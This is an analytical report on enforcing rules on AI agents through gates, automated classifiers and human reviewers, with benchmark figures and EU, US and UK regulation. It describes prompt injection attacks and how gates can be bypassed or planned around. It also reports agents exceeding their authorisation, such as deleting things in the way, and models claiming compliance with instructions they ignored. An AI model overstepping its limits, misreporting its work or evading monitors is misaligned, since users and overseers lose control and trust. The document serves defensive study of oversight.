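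A gate cannot enforce a deadline such as "Every request is answered within 24 hours", because it can halt the agent but not the clock. This is so even though the rule is a safety property, since a violation is apparent as soon as the time runs out. The gate could enforce a limit of 50 agent steps, because a halted agent takes no further steps, but the customer would still have no reply. For a deadline in clock time, the company needs an alarm and a person who can answer the request.

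Some gates can do more than halt an agent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which extends this theory to AI agents, notes that monitors can enforce more rules if they can suppress actions and insert them again later. A gate that could send messages itself might send a standard acknowledgement before the deadline. This would satisfy a rule requiring a reply, but it wouldn't give the customer a useful one.

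The same paper identifies a more serious difficulty for agents, which is that Schneider's theory assumes the monitor can reliably recognise the events in the rule. "No outside email contains personal data" has the form of a safety property, but a gate can apply it only with a judge that recognises personal data, and that judge will make mistakes. A mathematical guarantee then covers how the gate responds to the judge's verdict, but not whether the verdict is correct. The €20,000 cap avoids this problem because the gate can read the amount from the payment.

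### Rules about many runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies rules that fail Schneider's first condition. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of a system's possible runs. One of the paper's examples is an average response time below one second across all runs. A single five-second response doesn't show whether the system complies, because nine others at 0.4 seconds would bring the average down to 0.86.

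Rules requiring equal treatment often have this form. Suppose a company requires that nationality not affect how its procurement agent ranks suppliers, and the agent ranks a Polish firm third. Checking whether nationality mattered requires knowing where the agent would have ranked an otherwise identical firm from another country, but the gate has only the ranking the agent actually produced.

For some hyperproperties, comparing a few runs is enough to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider call these k-safety hyperproperties, where k is the largest number of runs needed. An inspector could submit two bids that differ only in nationality and compare the results. An AI agent may rank the same bids differently on two occasions, so the inspector would have to repeat the test many times. A gate could in principle run such tests before releasing each ranking, but the company would have to pay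 for dozens of rankings for each one it used.

Companies can sometimes replace a rule of this kind with a stricter one that a gate can enforce. Janssen describes an organisation in which one agent reads confidential information about a planned deal and another sends messages to the trading desk. Each has permission for what it does. The organisation wants the confidential information to have no influence on the messages, but checking this strictly would require comparing them with the messages the second agent would have sent without that information. The gate can instead track where data came from and block any message derived from the deal documents. This rule works only if the records follow the data through every step, and Janssen notes that summarising the data can break the link to its source. The rule also blocks some messages that would have been the same without the confidential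 information.

### Which requirements belong in a gate

Schneider's result excludes some rules from a gate, but it does not say which of the remaining ones are worth putting there. Koch offers a rubric of six questions for that decision:

- Must the company prevent the harm before execution, or can it assess the harm afterwards?
- Can software obtain the necessary facts before the action?
- Can somebody write the requirement as a precise rule?
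- How much social or ethical judgement does it call for?
- How hard is a mistake to undo?
- Can the company log the result and attribute it clearly?

Koch applies the rubric to the procurement agent, whose employer has five requirements:

| Requirement | Suitability for a gate, according to Koch | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders | High | Restricted vendor directory, and a check of the vendor's identity before each order |
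| Purchases above €5,000 require human approval | High | A gate that holds the order until a person approves it |
| The agent may use only the systems that procurement needs | High to medium | Limited credentials, and authorisation of particular tools and actions |
| Supplier ranking should be fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Design of the ranking method, regular audits and human review of exceptions |
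| The company can attribute and replay every action that changes something | Medium to high | Logging during execution, with storage and replay afterwards |

Before scoring a requirement, Koch rewrites it in seven parts: who acts, the type of action, what it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence and the person responsible. For the approval threshold, the procurement agent creates a purchase order with a vendor. The condition is an amount above €5,000, the decision is to escalate, and the evidence is a record of who approved the order and when. The finance director might be responsible for the rule.

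Filling in the parts exposes questions that the original sentence leaves open. An order for €4,800 of equipment comes to €5,760 with 20% tax, so the company has to decide which figure counts. It also has to decide whether the threshold applies to each order or to a vendor's total for the month, which would require the history. Once the company has answered these questions, the rule is precise enough for software to apply.

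Fair ranking is hard to express as a condition. Koch rates it low because "fair and contestable" is too open-ended for a fixed test before each action. A second reason, from the theory of hyperproperties, is that unequal treatment may appear only across many rankings, so the difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. The company could have the gate require the agent to compare at least three quotes before it orders. That rule might be useful, but an agent could follow it every time and still favour the same supplier. Koch warns against narrowing a broad requirement into a misleading test of this kind.

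The other three ratings depend on how the company builds the agent. A vendor list is much easier to enforce when the agent has only procurement tools and limited credentials, since there are fewer actions to check. The ratings are Koch's judgement, and nobody has yet tested them in a working procurement department. They are plausible for this agent, but a company that buys from thousands of new vendors a year might find its approved list much harder to maintain.

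### Where coverage runs out

A rule that is precise and enforceable in theory can still miss actions that the gate does not receive in a usable form. Schneider pointed out that a ban on sending messages works only if its definition of sending covers every way the system can send one, some of which may be deep inside the system.

Rules are difficult to enforce on agents that write and run code. An agent might write a script and run it with one tool call, which the gate receives as a single step even though the script performs many operations. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine for agents and includes a rule against uploading a copy of a server list unless the agent has rewritten the file since copying it. The engine can apply this rule exactly if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. It can only approximate the rule if the agent has a general command line, because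 it then receives each action as a string of text.

A company can reduce this problem by running the code in a confined environment that checks each operation, as *AgentBouncer* does for system calls. Such a check can stop a program from opening a connection, but it may not be able to determine whether an upload is part of the job the user requested. Kaptein and colleagues leave open how to combine these low-level checks with a gate that has that context.

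Many rules use A, the agent's recorded purpose, owner and permissions, which an unregistered agent lacks. A gate can refuse an agent with no record, but only if the agent's actions reach the gate. An employee who connects an unapproved agent to a work account may let it bypass the gate. The systems that hold the data and money can prevent this if they all refuse requests that lack the gate's authorisation.

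Registration can also become outdated, because an agent that installs a new tool or changes its own instructions is no longer quite the agent the company approved. Kaptein and colleagues compare a fingerprint of the agent's definition with the registered one at the start of each task, which detects earlier changes but not those made during the task. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying the agent's credentials to its current configuration, so that any change invalidates them until somebody approves the agent again.

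Several agents' actions may violate a rule only in combination. A gate can use the shared state Σ to connect what one agent read with a message another sent, but only if it updates Σ quickly enough. Kyvvu's engine lets copies of this state differ briefly while many agents run at once, so it may miss violations, according to the paper. When one agent delegates a task to another, it is also unclear how much of the second agent's history should count against the first. If too little carries over, the first agent appears never to have touched the sensitive data, but if everything does, ordinary delegation soon makes every agent look suspect.

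Small actions can also add up to harm. A gate can total payments because they share a unit, but information has no such unit, and ten harmless facts may together reveal something confidential. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, found no mechanism that limits an agent's total use of information to what its task requires. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing agents' behaviour, considers runtime monitors the most practical of the methods it compares. However, it finds that their guarantees cover only one step or a short sequence, and that no current system reliably connects the safety of single actions with the safety of the whole task at scale.

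Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents do not plan around the gate. They considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but fragile, and they concede that their method catches incidental violations but cannot anticipate a strategy.

All of these gaps widen when the agents belong to different organisations. Surapani and colleagues consider a case where one company's agent hands a task to another company's agent, and the two companies share no identity system, policy vocabulary or logs. Each company can check only its own side. The first company's gate can refuse to send the task or remove confidential data from it, but once the task has left, only the second company's rules apply.

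## How often do gates and human reviewers get it right?

Unlike a spending cap, a rule about confidential data or the user's wishes requires judgment to apply, and that judgment can be wrong. Companies use a language model or a person as the judge, and several studies from 2026 measured how well each performs.

The two most important rates are recall, the share of harmful actions that the judge catches, and the false-block rate, the share of harmless actions that it stops. Papers often report accuracy instead, which is the share of all decisions that are correct. Accuracy can look good even when the judge catches almost no harmful actions.

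### Automatic checks on benchmarks

Koch cites two benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) on which older models scored poorly. On WebGuard, from 2025, leading models without special safeguards predicted the outcome of web actions with less than 60% accuracy and recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones. On Agent-SafetyBench, from 2024, no agent scored above 60% for safety. That benchmark graded the agents' own conduct with no gate in place, so its results support having a gate but don't measure how well one works. Developers have since replaced the models that both benchmarks tested.

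In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges decide whether a proposed tool call is safe, given the user's request and the agent's steps so far. The test set contains 7,188 steps from three older collections. In AgentHarm, users make harmful requests. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads (prompt injection). Agent Security Bench mixes several kinds of attack. The researchers also trained their own judge, TS-Guard, and compared it with general models and text-moderation filters.

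| | AgentHarm (731 steps) | Agent Security Bench (5,237 steps) | AgentDojo (1,220 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TS-Guard** | 85% accuracy, 97% recall | 95% accuracy, 94% recall | 92% accuracy, 89% recall |
| **GPT-4o, a general model from 2024** | 75% accuracy, 96% recall | 66% accuracy, 60% recall | 56% accuracy, 100% recall |
| **Qwen3Guard, a text filter** | 81% accuracy, 85% recall | 54% accuracy, 8% recall | 71% accuracy, 2% recall |

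On AgentDojo, GPT-4o caught all 352 harmful calls, but its accuracy implies that it also flagged about 540 of the 868 harmless ones. Qwen3Guard missed 98% of the harmful calls but still got 71% of its decisions right, the same share as a gate that allowed every call. TS-Guard's figures imply that it caught 89% of harmful calls and flagged 7% of harmless ones. TS-Guard had an advantage on Agent Security Bench because some of its training data came from other parts of that collection.

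*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer judge that does slightly better. It is a small model trained on runs that are identical up to one decision, after which one takes a harmful action and the others take safe ones. This teaches the model to judge the action itself instead of treating certain tools as suspicious. On two sets of single steps, StepGuard averaged 84.8% accuracy, against 84.0% for TS-Guard and 81.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It scored 95.7% on steps from AgentDojo but only 73.8% on steps from AgentHarm. This may be because the planted instructions in AgentDojo usually pull the agent away from what the user asked for, which a judge can notice, while in AgentHarm the user's own request is the problem.

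Both teams also tested their judges as gates on running agents. Mou and colleagues had the gate send a warning back to the agent instead of ending the task. Harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average, and agents under attack completed about 10% more of their legitimate work, presumably because the warning steered them back to it. With StepGuard as the gate, successful attacks fell by 77.3%, so nearly a quarter of the attacks that would have worked without it still did. The completion of legitimate tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. These attacks came from existing collections, and an attacker who can probe a particular gate might do better.

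### Automatic checks in products

Benchmarks contain far more attacks than ordinary work does, so figures from products in use are useful even when the seller publishes them. The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a classifier that makes those decisions instead. Its fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

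| | Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | Harmful actions missed, out of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but lets through more than twice as many harmful actions. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, and Anthropic chose to interrupt users less.

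The 52 real actions are cases in which Claude tried to do more than the user had authorised, such as deleting something that seemed to be in the way. About nine of them were missed, a rate of 17%. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so it leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

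In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted something that resembled permission without checking whether it covered an action with such large effects. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

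Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) adds tests by outside firms. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of those attacks, so the improvement did not come only from memorising examples.

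Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The gate explains little of this, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off. The results for OpenAI's rival product, Codex, are more informative about gating, because attacks on the GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a 69% reduction. That is close to the 65% and 77% from the two benchmark studies. However, the two Codex modes may differ in more than the reviewer, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

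Google sells a similar check to businesses under the name semantic governance policies. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a language model compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with rules that the customer writes in plain English, and the call must pass both comparisons. The documentation gives no error rates. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, reported in late November that the feature was still in preview. She quotes a Google engineer's warning that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. The check skips streamed responses, which reach the agent piece by piece as the model writes them.

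One of Google's sample rules blocks automated refunds above $75, which ordinary software could enforce more reliably than the model. The model is more useful for a rule like Google's example that lets a finance team send unreleased results only to colleagues, because it has to recognise what counts as unreleased results.

Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* advises customers to start in audit mode and compile a report of what the controls "would have blocked". A customer can use this report to estimate its own false-block rate, which will depend on its agents and rules. The report can't be used to estimate the miss rate, because it omits harmful calls that the model would have allowed. To measure the miss rate, the customer has to submit harmful calls deliberately and count how many get through.

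Few buyers will find such figures already available. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use and judged that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. That rating covers only the technology's availability. Ansari assessed resistance to attack separately and found that it varied substantially.

### How well people review

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in the March figures and 97% in the August ones. Rates this high could reflect inattention, but they don't prove it, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of the proposed commands if 97% were harmless. To measure attention, somebody has to insert a command that the reviewer should refuse.

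Anthropic gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

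The classifier caught almost everything the testers caught. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. On this evidence, adding a routine human check to the classifier would help very little.

Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison, and the article gives no false-block rate for the test. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The decline over a session may not be entirely due to fatigue, since people who click quickly through prompts reach their fiftieth one sooner. Still, only a very large bias could explain most of the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

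Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

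Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A company that relies on human approval therefore has to find out how many actions still reach a human.

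Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why such results are to be expected. A person supervising an agent has to follow its plan, tool calls and reasoning while trying to do their own work, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. Under that pressure, people take shortcuts. They tend to accept a suggestion because a machine made it (automation bias), and to agree more readily when they see the machine's answer before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

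Their larger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. Bainbridge observed that as a machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice, and so is least prepared for the rare emergency when the operator has to step in. A developer who has stopped writing code may eventually be unable to recognise a bad change.

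The evidence for this loss of skill is less direct than the evidence for fatigue. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from approving payments. Others concern overreliance on chatbots or automation in general. None of the studies they describe measured whether reviewers of AI agents caught fewer harmful actions after months of reviewing. Bainbridge's argument makes such a decline likely, but nobody has yet shown how large it is.

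Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they are given to read. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), Shin told AI systems to open files one at a time, then compared their claims with their tool-call logs. Under default conditions, all six models in the main experiment ignored the instruction every time, including one that had promised to follow it in all ten of its runs. Nine people who read only the systems' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which the system had complied. They could have got that score by distrusting every session, so their low agreement with each other is a better sign that they struggled. It was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow instructions better. Even so, a reviewer would be unwise to approve an action based on the agent's own description when the log is available.

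### One million actions a day

Even an accurate gate produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the gate catches 90% of the harmful actions and flags 1% of the harmless ones. These rates are illustrative, but better than most of the benchmark results.

- Of the 100 harmful actions, the gate catches 90 and misses 10.
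- Of the 999,900 harmless actions, it flags 9,999.
- Altogether it flags 10,089 actions, of which 90 are harmful, or about one in 112.

If a person spends three minutes on each flagged action, reviewing one day's flagged actions takes 504 hours, which would occupy 63 people for eight hours each. Each reviewer handles 160 cases a day, of which only one or two are harmful.

The general formula for the share of flagged actions that are really harmful is

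share = hr ÷ (hr + (1 − h)f)

where h is the fraction of all actions that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false-block rate. Here h is 0.0001, so (1 − h)f is about 0.01, over a hundred times larger than hr, which is 0.00009. Raising recall to 100% would add only ten true alarms and would hardly change the share. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless action in 11,000. A test on 10,000 harmless calls, the size of Anthropic's, would be too small to confirm a rate that low.

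This also explains why benchmark results do not carry over to daily work. In the AgentDojo test, 29% of the steps were harmful, and about 83% of TS-Guard's alarms were correct. If TS-Guard had the same recall and false-block rate in this company, only about 0.1% of its alarms would be correct, because a much smaller share of the actions would be harmful.

The table applies the rates measured in the studies to the same million actions, and the resulting workloads differ widely. It shows how a rate translates into a workload, but it does not rank the products, because the rates come from different tests.

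| | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Review at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illustrative gate (90% recall, 1% false blocks)** | 90 of 100 | 9,999 | 504 hours |
| **Rates of Anthropic's classifier, March 2026 (83%, 0.4%)** | 83 of 100 | about 4,000 | about 204 hours |
| **Rates of TS-Guard on AgentDojo (89%, 7.4%)** | 89 of 100 | about 74,000 | about 3,700 hours |

These workloads assume that a person examines every alarm, so the result depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop 12 of the 90 that the illustrative gate had flagged and approve the other 78. The company would spend 504 hours on review and stop far fewer harmful actions than if it had simply blocked everything the gate flagged. Reviewers who know that a gate has flagged an action may be more careful than the testers,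 who had no warning. But they may soon learn to ignore the warnings if 111 of every 112 are false.

A gate can also refuse every flagged action without asking a person. This saves the 504 hours and stops all 90 harmful actions, but it also blocks 9,999 harmless ones. Anthropic makes this bearable by giving the agent a reason for each refusal, so that it can look for a safer way to do the job. A false block then usually leads to one retry. The software turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This works in programming, where the agent can often reach the same result another way. It works less well for a payment to a particular supplier, where the only alternative is not to pay.

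### Narrowing the gate

The company can also check fewer actions. Suppose it applies the gate only to payments to new recipients, deletions of shared data and messages that leave the company. These make up 20,000 of the million daily actions but include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. With the same 90% recall and 1% false-block rate, the gate catches 72 harmful actions and raises 199 false alarms, so more than a quarter of the alarms are now real. Reviewing all 271 takes about 14 hours, which two people can manage.

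Because the gate checks fewer actions, the company misses 28 harmful actions a day instead of 10. Eight pass through the gate and 20 never reach it. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what those 20 actions are. If most are edits that somebody can undo, the company has lost little.

Narrowing the gate works only if harm is concentrated in the action types it checks. If the 100 harmful actions were spread evenly over the million, only two would be among the 20,000 checked. The gate would catch one or two a day, still raise about 200 false alarms, and leave 98 harmful actions unchecked. So the company needs to know where its agents do damage before it decides what to check, and past logs are the obvious place to look.

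Claude Code already narrows its gate in this way. Tools that only read or search files skip the classifier, as do edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. Google's customers can also attach a rule to a single tool, such as one that issues refunds, and the model applies the rule only when an agent proposes to use that tool.

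### Better questions for reviewers

In the same Claude Code data, users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They evidently read some of what they are asked to approve, so poor results from routine approval do not show that people are useless as reviewers. Plans are better to review because they arrive less often and describe the whole job, and the user knows what the job was supposed to be. These rejection rates do not measure how well users detect harm, because users may reject a plan for being slow or inelegant, and no one planted dangerous plans to see how many would get through.

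People are also likely to help most where the classifier is weakest. Its typical mistake was to misread how much the user had consented to, and the user can settle that in a few seconds by answering a question such as "Do you want to overwrite the shared history of this project?" Users know their own wishes, and training cannot give the classifier that knowledge. Anthropic's paid testers had no such advantage, since the work wasn't theirs. This favours sending doubtful cases to the person who gave the instruction, at least when the doubt is about whether the action was authorised. It would not help with a user who wants something harmful.

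Mitchell and colleagues are pessimistic about current practice but propose several remedies. The company can define in advance which actions the agent may take alone, so that it asks for approval less often. It can let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the reviewer all the changes together, as long as none takes effect before the review. It can also assign review to someone who doesn't benefit when the action goes ahead, rotate reviewers before they tire, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. The paper draws these measures from research on other kinds of automation and does not test them on agents. It also cites early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance, so companies may struggle to keep such measures in place.

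A company can check whether the other proposals are working by planting known errors among the cases its reviewers see, as Anthropic once did with its testers, and counting how many they catch. In the narrowed example, the two reviewers handle 271 alarms a day. Ten planted cases a day would add half an hour of work and, within a month, give the company about 300 cases from which to estimate its reviewers' recall. If recall falls late in the day, a sensible first step is to shorten shifts. If it is as low as 13.6% from the start, the company should stop counting human approval as a safeguard for those actions.

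## What may regulators demand of providers, and of single actions?

Anthropic and Google built their gates by choice, and as of December 2026 few companies are legally required to do the same. The newer AI laws give public authorities wide powers over the companies that develop models. Fewer rules cover single actions, and some of the most important of these do not apply yet. Depending on the rule, the requirement may be a check before the action, an ability to intervene while the agent is running, or only a record.

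### A European case, step by step

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build on them. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". Nannini and colleagues explain that these are models that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, or that the European Commission has designated. Providers of these models must assess and reduce dangers such as loss of control over the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since August 2, 2026.

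Suppose the Commission hears that agents built on one such model keep finding ways around the access limits that companies set for them. The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the procedure. The European Commission's *Article 91* covers requests for information, *Article 92* covers evaluations, and *Article 93* covers corrective measures. A case could go through six steps:

1. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. It can do so again before each later step.
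2. The Commission requests documents or other information. It must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
3. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office may evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model and its source code.
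4. The Commission may request measures. These include steps to comply with the Act, mitigation of a systemic risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
5. The provider may offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make them binding and close the case.
6. If the provider does not carry out a requested measure, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt AI systems.

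The Commission may request mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may request withdrawal, a more drastic measure, whenever the request is necessary and appropriate. This lower threshold could help in an emergency, but a court would probably still expect evidence before upholding a withdrawal.

The procedure is far too slow to stop a single action, and its measures apply to the whole model and every agent that uses it.

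However, the Commission might use the procedure to require a gate. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that mitigation could include restricting a model's internet access until its provider has dealt with a safety problem. Such an order would affect every later action but would work best when the provider runs the tools itself, as Anthropic does for web search. When the customer's application runs them, the provider could at most withhold the model's reply, and it usually would not know the customer's rules.

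So far the Commission has used the early steps. According to Soares, it asked in its first formal requests how providers secure their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the Commission was still assessing replies from the two companies about agents that had hacked other firms.

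A company that builds an agent on someone else's model generally answers to a national market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems as products. According to Perez, if a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. The authority can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate the division of work between these authorities and the AI Office, which could delay a response.

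### Incident reports and audits

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without waiting for a request. The rule relies on the provider's willingness to report, and according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file one required report.

Two American states impose similar duties on large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

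Both laws define one kind of reportable incident in the same words, which Perez quotes. The model must deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that orders the wrong monitors falls far short of this definition. Neither law lets an official interrupt the model during or after an incident, so both give inspectors information but no control over actions.

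Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, will also require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described this in July 2026 as the first such requirement in any state. An annual audit takes place even when nobody has reported a problem, so it could find failures that the developer missed or kept quiet, though possibly up to a year after they happened.

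Federal law has no equivalent, but the government has forced models off the market by other means. On June 12, as Perez recounts, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring its public model on July 1, after training a classifier to block the jailbreak the government had cited.

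That order gave real control over a whole model to an authority outside the execution path. But the government could not limit the effect to the foreign users it was worried about, let alone to a single action.

### High-risk duties now start in December 2027

The AI Act's rules on logs, human oversight and the conduct of deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems. Many papers written before the EU changed the date say that these rules took effect in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change and entered into force on July 27.

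The new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, it is August 2, 2028. The artificialintelligenceact.eu pages *Article 14*, on human oversight, and *Article 26*, on deployers, list the new dates.

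Even then, many agents will remain outside these rules, because the classification depends mainly on the area of use and much less on what the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, even if it only ranks CVs for a human recruiter. An agent that processes invoices and triggers payments is high-risk in their analysis only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. They list no high-risk category for coding agents, which may deploy software and manage cloud infrastructure.

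The procurement agent from the earlier example would therefore probably not be high-risk. If it is not, the Act's high-risk rules would not require anyone to log its €6,200 order or hold it for approval, in 2026 or 2028.

### Logs, stop buttons and one real gate

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically over their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months.

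Logging an agent's actions may not be enough to explain a decision. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe agents they deployed to check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The software logged the agents' tool calls, but nobody could trace those calls to the decision about a particular applicant. They found such problems through an internal audit or by observing the working system, not through a simulated attack. American credit law is stricter on this point, because a lender that refuses an application must give the specific reasons accurately. The lender therefore needs a record that connects each decision with the factors behind it.

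Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the wording reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". An agent that acts without asking for approval could satisfy this rule, as long as somebody can halt it.

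Article 14 arguably still requires a gate sometimes. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, and its extent must match the system's autonomy. When an agent emails confidential data, a stop button cannot prevent the first leak, but a hold before sending can. A recital, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, supports this reading with a reference, quoted by Perez, to built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". But a recital does not create duties, and in early 2026 the technical standard on oversight was still a working draft. A company that assumed a stop button was enough for irreversible actions would be taking a legal risk, though it would have a respectable argument.

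Article 14(5) does require a check before the action, but only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Legislators can evidently write a gate into law, but this one does not cover payments, deletions or messages.

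Under Article 26, deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it operates. They must suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, so this safeguard also depends on someone noticing a problem first.

### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to agents. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Nannini and colleagues list the article among the rules for recruitment agents. If such an agent rejects an applicant without human involvement, the employer may break the law as soon as the rejection takes effect.

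The simplest way to comply with Article 22 is to have a person consider the case before the decision is final, so the article is the closest thing to a general gating rule now in force. The person must have real influence over the decision. The EU's data protection authorities rule out a "token gesture" in guidelines they revised in 2018. An employer would have weak grounds for claiming compliance if its reviewers missed most of the dangerous actions they saw, as Anthropic's testers did.

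The article makes exceptions, allowing a company to automate the decision fully if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision, so the human check may come after the decision and only on request.

Article 22 also protects only human beings, and only from decisions about them, so it does not cover an agent that buys the wrong monitors from a company or deletes a shared database.

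### Financial supervisors and Singapore

*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarises *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published on November 24, 2026. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even when another company supplies it. The firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls those risks need "in real time and in stress situations".

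A firm could not easily meet that expectation with audits alone, since an audit provides no real-time control. Rules for automated trading require checks before an order reaches the market, but the FCA does not prescribe a gate for every payment, so the firm has to choose its controls and justify them. This flexibility suits agents that differ widely, but an inspector then has to judge each firm's reasoning instead of checking its controls against a fixed rule.

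The FCA also advises firms that receive instructions from other people's agents to work out how to recognise an agent, what its owner has consented to and what it may do. They should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents at all. A bank that followed this advice would check the payment at the receiving end, where the agent's operator cannot easily bypass the check.

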